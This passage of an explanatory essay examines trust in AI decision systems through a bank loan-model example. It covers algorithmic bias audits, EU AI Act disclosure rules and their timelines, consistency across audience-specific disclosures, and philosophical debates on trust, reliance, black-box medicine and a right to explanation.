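As a remedy, human review helps only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion. An applicant should therefore ask whether the reviewer will look at her documents before seeing the model's recommendation, and has the authority to reverse it. In the last Geneva workshop, support for a right to contact a human weakened in the highest-stakes scenarios because participants doubted that the hospital could provide it.

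### Groups with reason for distrust

Some people start with more doubt because similar systems have treated people like them badly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

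A Black patient who knows this history can reasonably demand more evidence than a white patient does. Suppose one patient thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system treats her group fairly, and another thinks the chance is 20 per cent. The system then passes an audit that fair systems pass 90 per cent of the time and unfair ones pass 45 per cent of the time. The first patient's estimate should rise to 67 per cent and the second's to 33 per cent. The system would have to pass two more independent audits of the same quality for the second patient's estimate to reach 67 per cent.

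She may be less likely to get them if her group is small, because audits provide the weakest evidence about small groups. An auditor who samples the group directly can also ask its members which harms to look for. A general campaign to build trust would add no evidence and, if it succeeded, would make people more vulnerable to a system that might still be unfair.

### Whether to buy, repair or permit a system

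The builders in the survey by Smith and colleagues imagined choosing a model for a customer chatbot, a decision close to the one a bank makes. Of these builders, 77 per cent put at least one item about a model's governance (such as its documentation, audits or testing) in their top three, up from 56 per cent for the magnetic pole question. Yet only 19 per cent chose reports comparing the models' accuracy, fairness and safety, while 55 per cent chose a model's ability to explain its answers.

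A bank takes a risk if it chooses a model for explanations that look good in a sales demonstration, because they do not show how often the model will be wrong about the bank's own customers. The bank would learn more by running each model on a few thousand of its past applications. The supplier's documents may not include this error rate either. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information in them uneven and often lacking.

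Developers need more detail than anyone else because they have to find the cause of a failure. They can see from an average error rate that something is wrong with the loan model, but they need details, such as 40 misjudged files from seasonal workers, to see where the cause might be. Explanations can mislead developers despite their technical skill. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists using tools such as SHAP trusted the output too much and misunderstood the charts.

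The survey is less informative about regulators. The policymakers surveyed rated information about training data, effects on society and independent audits more highly than the other groups did. But in the policy scenario they judged a chatbot's summary of transparency standards, so they were acting as users, and their choices resembled those for the magnetic pole question. A regulator deciding whether a bank may use a model needs the power to demand records and repeat tests, because the supplier has an interest in the result.

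### Differences between countries

In surveys, attitudes to AI differ widely between countries, though most of the figures are for 2025. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, compares more than 30 countries. People in Indonesia and China were far more optimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In a separate comparison, workers in India and Nigeria had the highest trust in AI and the most deliberate use of it at work, while workers in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany were comparatively low on both.

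Such comparisons are hard to interpret. Online surveys in countries such as India and Indonesia tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. People in different countries also answer questionnaires differently. Japanese respondents were among the least likely to agree with the statements about AI, which covered both nervousness and excitement. That may reflect a reluctance to agree with strong statements more than distrust of AI.

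AI experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. According to Stanford HAI, 84 per cent of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. For school education, the figures were 61 and 24 per cent. Experts know more about what AI can do, but many of them also earn their living from it, and the survey doesn't show how much each of these affects their answers. The survey also measured expected benefits rather than trust, and a person can expect AI to improve medicine in general without trusting the model at her own hospital.

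Distrust extends to the people who make AI. In August, Euronews reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) that people surveyed in Europe and America were wary of the technology and of the executives who promote it, and trusted the makers even less than their products. This limits how much companies can achieve by publishing more about themselves, because readers who distrust a company will discount its reports. End-users in a focus group held by Smith and colleagues raised the same problem. They wanted to know where their data went, and one asked of the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

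### What the law requires for each group

Under the European Union's AI Act, different people receive different information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses affected, so the delay covers the loan model. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

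| Who receives it | What the Act requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People who talk to an AI system | Notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| People who see or hear AI-generated content | Machine-readable marks, and labels on deepfakes and some texts | In force, with marking extended to older systems on 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
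| People about whom such a system informs a decision | Notice that the deployer is using it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| People whom such a decision harms | An explanation of the system's role and the main reasons | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but tied to the postponed rules |
| Regulators | Documents, access to systems and inspections | In force for the duties that already apply |

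*Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) explains that people who talk to an AI system must receive notice that it is AI, whatever the level of risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), they must receive this notice by their first interaction with the system. The duty does not cover staff who use AI to help them serve a customer. An applicant who talks to the bank's chatbot must therefore be told that it is AI, but this rule does not require anyone to tell her if a loan officer reads out the chatbot's answer.

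The rules for deployers would give the bank much of what it needs to judge a model. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to spell out how companies can comply. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start even later, on 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the loan model goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the supplier could keep selling it for years without providing the required instructions. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

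A refused applicant's position is the least clear. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises her right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not change. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could plausibly argue that no decision qualifies until then.

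She can fall back on an older right. The Union's data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by automated means and lets people ask how such a decision was reached. A phone company had refused a woman a contract because of a credit score, and in February 2025 the Union's highest court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data. The right is less certain when a loan officer genuinely makes the decision herself. According to Kowalski, lawmakers were still considering changes to data protection law in August 2026.

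The Omnibus made two further changes that matter to a bank. The bank must support its staff in learning about AI, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. It may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. This could help with the missing records that weaken many fairness audits, although the law does not require the bank to check for bias.

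Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes that formal enforcement began on that date for the rules already in force, including duties on developers of general-purpose models. For systems under its supervision, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts, and order the company to provide access and explanations.

Two American state laws on the most powerful models give the public and state officials information about a developer's conduct, but neither gives a refused loan applicant any information about her own case. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within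 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The duties to the general public that already apply in Europe match policymakers' priorities better than users'. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about a third of policymakers chose knowing that something is AI-generated as one of their top two priorities, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of end-users and builders. Smith and colleagues suggest calling such rules disclosure laws, so that nobody assumes the rules have settled the question of transparency.

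### Keeping different versions honest

If each group needs different information, a supplier has to write several versions, and it can use them to tell each group what that group wants to hear. It could tell the bank that the loan model reduces defaults, tell applicants that it ignores race, and tell the regulator that it has passed an audit. All three statements could be true even if the model assesses 95 per cent of salaried applicants correctly but only 70 per cent of self-employed ones. Readers are less likely to discover this gap when the supplier tailors each message skilfully.

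A single document for everyone would prevent the supplier from giving different groups conflicting accounts, but few applicants would read it. Smith and colleagues recommend several formats that convey similar information, and they warn companies not to treat users' unfamiliarity with system cards as a reason to publish less. Offering several formats addresses the risk of conflicting accounts only if the versions agree and someone can check that they do.

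Versions written for different groups need a common record to stay consistent. Every version should describe the same release of the model and draw on the same tests, and each claim in a short version should point to the full result behind it. An applicant's one-page notice could include the sentence "This model is less accurate for self-employed people" and link to the table of figures. The notice can leave out how the supplier calculated them.

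A supplier can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to include. One test is to imagine the readers exchanging documents. If a self-employed applicant found a fact in the regulator's version that would have led her to appeal, her own version was inadequate. If a supplier has to withhold something, for instance because disclosing it would help fraudsters, the supplier should say so in the short version.

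Most applicants will never make this comparison, so somebody has to make it for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a provision for public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators. These bodies can go through the authority that supervises the system to obtain the documents the AI Act requires. An equality regulator could then check 50 refusal letters against the bank's files and the supplier's test results. But the Act will not require most of those documents until the high-risk rules begin.

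## Does trust in AI require more than demonstrated reliability?

A good record can justify relying on an AI system in cases like those it has already handled. Trusting the people behind the system also depends on their motives and on whether they will answer for mistakes. People harmed by a decision may have a right to know the reasons for it, even if the system is rarely wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust the system itself, but that dispute matters less in practice than it may seem.

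### Disappointment and betrayal

Much of the debate goes back to the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier made in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the contrasting example of a colleague who promises to knock on your door when it is time to teach and then doesn't. You can reasonably feel betrayed, because you trusted the colleague.

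*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier was more careful than the many later philosophers who concluded that every breach of trust is a betrayal. She wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". For example, a friend who forgets to meet you has let you down but hasn't betrayed you the way a friend who sold your secrets would have.

Suppose a loan officer relies on the bank's loan model and is disappointed when an applicant it recommended defaults. If she later learns that the supplier knew about a fault in the model and hid it, she can also feel betrayed by the supplier, though not by the model.

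### The argument that people cannot trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses Baier's distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The argument considers three accounts of trust in turn:

1. A person can be confident that an AI system will do something, believe it is competent to do it, and be vulnerable if it fails.
2. On the rational account, trust requires nothing else. It is a prediction that the other party will perform, so people could trust AI in this sense.
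3. But a prediction is not trust. An employer might treat his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him to behave, but they don't trust him, so he can disappoint them but not betray them.
4. On the affective account, the trusted party must also act out of goodwill, and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. AI feels nothing, so nothing moves it.
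5. On the normative account, the trusted party must have an obligation to the person and deserve blame for failing to meet it. AI cannot bear moral responsibility.
6. AI therefore satisfies only the rational account, which describes reliance.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because someone who thinks trust is just a well-founded prediction can accept Ryan's claims about feelings and responsibility and still reject the conclusion. Most research on trust in AI fits that view, because its definition of trust leaves out goodwill. By Ryan's standard, the questionnaires in those studies measure people's confidence in something they rely on rather than trust.

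To support step 3, Ryan observes that trust does not follow past performance as closely as reliance does. For example, people sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken earlier ones. But accounts of trust that add goodwill or obligation to reliance have problems too. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Professionals may also trust a colleague's competence without caring much whether the colleague likes them. These cases are a reason not to rule out trust in AI because of one definition, though they don't show that people can trust AI.

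Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Today's models can do far more, but that alone does not refute steps 4 and 5, since being able to do many tasks does not give a system feelings or make it morally responsible.

### Trust as not asking questions

Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, because one kind of trust is to stop questioning whether something will do its job. A beginner halfway up a cliff relies on her rope to save her life, but she doesn't trust it in this sense because she keeps wondering whether it will hold. An experienced climber relies on her rope and also trusts it, so she can concentrate on the climb without thinking about the rope.

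A climber with this attitude accepts without hesitation that the rope will hold and also tends to dismiss doubts about it, though a frayed strand would still make her look again. Nguyen thinks people need such attitudes because nobody has the time or attention to check everything they depend on.

Nguyen's reaction to a car accident suggests that this kind of trust is not a belief about goodwill. After another driver swerved across the road and hit him head-on, he thought no worse of the average driver's intentions and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer stop worrying about them.

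It is harder to explain how an object could betray anyone. Nguyen starts with memory. People feel betrayed when their memory begins to fail because it had been part of how they think and act, even though memory has no goodwill toward them. Tools can similarly become part of what a person does. People are merely annoyed when a bookshelf collapses, but they react much more sharply when the steering fails in a moving car. Nguyen does not claim that the driver can morally blame the car.

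Ryan dismisses the related proposal that people can have "quasi trust" in machines, saying such trust is misplaced. But Nguyen can accept most of what Ryan says, because he describes the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust and recognises another that applies only to people and organisations.

Nguyen's account also explains why trust can be dangerous. A loan officer who no longer questions the model saves time, but she will be slow to notice if an update makes it worse, so her trust is less likely to be warranted. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they let new tools into their thinking too readily, and notes that a search engine can change without its users knowing.

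### Two kinds of trust, or one measure of reliance

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) defends it by treating trust in people and trust in AI as separate concepts. On this view, trust in a person may depend on goodwill or obligation, while trust in AI depends on reliability together with ethical requirements such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy.

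Zanotti and colleagues give the example of programs that detect skin cancer. Such a program can match doctors in testing and still do much worse on dark skin if the test included few patients with dark skin. In their view, the word "reliable" does not cover everything people should demand of the program.

This proposal avoids the charge of nonsense because it attributes no motives to machines, but it is less clear why the extra requirements should count as trust. Ryan could ask for much the same thing by asking for AI that is reliable and fair. Zanotti and colleagues answer that reliance does not capture the risk and vulnerability involved, but Ryan's account of reliance on AI already includes vulnerability. Zanotti and colleagues also describe the ethical requirements as a guarantee beyond past performance, but the bank would still need evidence that the model meets those requirements.

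Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance, much as speed is a property of walking. Whenever someone relies on a system, she trusts it to some degree. Her trust falls as she spends more effort monitoring the system, and rises with her confidence that it will succeed and with what she expects to gain.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to read X-rays. He follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and so do his colleagues. But Bob also studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and gets an engineer to build him a special interface. He relies on the AI as appropriately as his colleagues do but trusts it less.

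One advantage of this account is that researchers can measure the time people spend checking. The account also makes the unusual prediction that explanations might lower trust at first, because reading them takes effort, and raise it later if they make other checks unnecessary.

The weakness is that people also check less for reasons other than trust. An officer with no time to check would look trusting if researchers measured only her monitoring. Accounting for her low confidence should correct the result, but researchers would then have to find out what she believes, which was the original difficulty. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative version systematically.

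### Who answers for the system

If Ryan is right, the applicant should ask whether she can trust the bank that uses the model, the supplier that built it and the regulator that supervises them. Ryan makes the same point about eBay, where users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Al reaches a similar conclusion in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* but argues that trust has a function that is absent between people and machines.

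Ryan worries that, in practice, calling AI trustworthy moves responsibility away from the people who make and use it. Some philosophers argue that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its self-driving car had made the decision. If being held responsible makes companies more cautious, Ryan thinks that is good.

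Ryan offers no experiment showing that the phrase "trustworthy AI" changes whom people blame. The European Union's AI Act grew out of the guidelines for trustworthy AI, yet it places its duties on companies and public bodies, which is evidence against the strongest version of the worry. The phrase could still have a subtler effect, for instance by making a bank's staff more comfortable telling an applicant that "the system" had refused her.

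In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou and colleagues object to making trust the goal. Governments and technology companies often say that medical AI suffers from a "public trust deficit" and look for ways to fix it. Kerasidou and colleagues argue that this is ineffective at best and possibly dangerous, because trust can leave people exposed and the effort distracts from what would make the technology deserve trust. They want strong laws and regulation first, so that people can rely on the technology and get redress when it harms them. Deserved trust might then follow.

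For the applicant, this would mean a right of appeal, a regulator that can inspect the model, and penalties for a bank that ignores the model's faults. She could then be reasonably safe dealing with the bank even if she did not think well of it.

Staff do not need to trust an employer who treats them fairly only because he fears legal penalties, as long as the law is effective. If inspections stop, they can infer little from his good record about what he will do next, whereas an employer who cared about fairness would probably carry on as before. Motives therefore matter for prediction as well as for morality. A bank that tests its model for bias only because an inspector might call might likewise stop testing if inspections ended, and New York's poor enforcement of its law on hiring tools shows that inspections cannot be taken for granted.

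### Relying on what nobody understands

Understanding how a model works, like knowing a person's motives, might show whether good performance is likely to continue in new conditions. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often does without such understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have long prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, although scientists are still unsure why it works. In both cases, the evidence that the drug helps is much better than the explanation of how.

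London also warned that a plausible theory can mislead doctors about what works. Doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because patients who had them were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, the death rate was more than twice as high among patients who took one of two such drugs (63 of 755) as among those who took a placebo (26 of 743).

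London concluded that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable medical system to a more accurate one, and that regulators should instead require careful tests of how well a system does a particular task.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They drew on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can be justified in believing what they see, for example, without knowing how their eyes work. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer systems. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists its four criteria, which the bank could apply to its loan model as follows:

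- **Verification and validation:** does the software calculate what its designers intended, and do its predictions match what borrowers did?
- **Robustness:** do the results hold up when someone makes small changes to the data or the settings?
- **History:** where have systems like this one succeeded and failed?
- **Expert knowledge:** do specialists in lending and in modelling consider the method and the results sound?

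Durán and Jongsma also argued that transparency postpones the problem. If a doctor uses a second algorithm to explain the first, she needs a reason to believe the second, and that reason will probably be its reliability. They accepted that experts need some knowledge of a method to judge it, but denied that a doctor has to follow how the system reached each result.

### A record of the wrong task

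The most obvious objection is that a record covers only cases like those tested. Reliabilists can usually reply that the developer should test more kinds of cases. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a pneumonia project that presents a harder problem.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in great danger. A neural network made more accurate predictions, but nobody could read its reasoning. The researchers decided it was too risky to use because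 it might have learned the same pattern, or others they did not know to look for.

More test cases from the same hospitals would not have helped, because asthma patients there really did survive more often. A reliabilist can answer that the researchers had validated the model for the wrong task. They had tested how well it predicted deaths under existing care, but not how well it chose whom to send home. London's requirement that a model be tested for the particular task it will perform would rule out using this one to make that choice.

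That answer is correct, but a trial of sending patients home could have killed some of them before it revealed the fault. The researchers found it more safely and cheaply by reading a rule. The example shows that a bank should be wary of a model's record on one task when it plans to use the model for another, such as using a model that predicts defaults to decide whose credit limit to cut. Relying on a model without understanding it may still be justified in some cases.

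### Whether a particular decision was wrong

An applicant also cannot learn from a record whether the model was wrong about her. In the earlier example, the model approved 800 of the 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 720 would repay, and refused 200, of whom 80 would have repaid. Its accuracy was (720 + 120) / 1,000, or 84 per cent. But it was wrong about 80 of the 200 applicants it refused, or 40 per cent, so a refused applicant who relied on the overall error rate of 16 per cent would underestimate the chance that it made a mistake about her. In group B, it was wrong about 60 of the 400 applicants it refused, or 15 per cent.

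The bank could correct this misunderstanding by publishing the error rate for refusals, if it could estimate that rate. But she would still not know whether she was one of the 80.

Supporters of reliabilism can reply that an explanation would not tell the rejected loan applicant whether the decision was right either, because it can accurately describe why the model rejected her even if the model is wrong about whether she would repay. They can also reply that she can challenge the decision without understanding the model, for instance by asking the bank to check the facts in her file. Both replies are partly persuasive, but she can check the facts much more efficiently if she knows which ones counted against her.

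Both sides can accept that a trustworthy system can be wrong. Ferrario notes that even well-calibrated reliance can lead to a mistake in a single case. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a well-tested system that gives one dangerous recommendation. A doctor who rejects the recommendation because it conflicts with agreed guidelines may help that patient, but she would be wrong to ignore the system from then on.

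### A right to reasons

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argued that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them. She based this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests within such institutions. People need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and the reasons for a decision afterwards so that they can hold the institution to account for mistakes and unfairness.

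Suppose the loan model were never wrong, so that every applicant it refused would have defaulted. A refused applicant still could not tell whether to pay off a credit card or wait a year before applying again. She also could not object if the bank had judged her by something it should not have considered, such as her religion. If Vredenburgh is right, she is entitled to more than an accurate decision.

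London's examples do not refute this argument, because a patient who takes lithium wants the treatment to work and can usually decline it, while the applicant did not choose the model and cannot opt out of its refusal. Durán and Jongsma's position is easier to reconcile with Vredenburgh's. They held that a reliable result is necessary but not sufficient to justify what a doctor does with it, since the doctor also has to consider what is good for the patient. They could therefore accept a duty to give reasons while denying that reasons make the result more likely to be true.

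A more serious reply is that a readable model may make more mistakes. Suppose the opaque model wrongly refuses 60 of the 600 applicants in group B who would repay, and a readable model wrongly refuses 90. Choosing the readable model would give every refused applicant reliable reasons, but it would wrongly refuse 30 more people. Rudin's work suggests that banks rarely face so large a difference with data of this kind. When they do, Vredenburgh's argument does not by itself determine how many more mistaken refusals to accept in exchange for reliable reasons.

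### What evidence could settle

The two sides share some views despite their opposing slogans. Ryan, Zanotti and colleagues, and Ferrario all think that an AI system should perform reliably before people use it for anything important. London and Vredenburgh could both object to a bank that bought an untested model because its explanations sounded sensible. Evidence could narrow the remaining disagreements, but each is partly about concepts or values.

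| Question | What evidence could show | What would remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Can people trust a model? | Whether they stop checking it and feel betrayed when it fails | Whether those feelings make sense towards something that cannot care about them |
| Does talk of trustworthy AI protect companies? | Whether the phrase changes whom people blame | How much responsibility companies should bear for faults they could not foresee |
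| Does reliance require understanding? | How often inspecting a model reveals dangers that tests miss | How much risk of an undiscovered fault is acceptable |
| Do people have a right to reasons? | How much accuracy the reasons cost, and whether they help people to appeal | How many mistaken decisions the reasons are worth |

Ryan and Nguyen could watch the same loan officer for a year, agree about everything she did and felt, and still disagree about whether she trusted the model. The bank can leave that question open, but it has to decide how many mistaken refusals to accept in exchange for reasons for the model's decisions, because choosing a model commits it to an answer.
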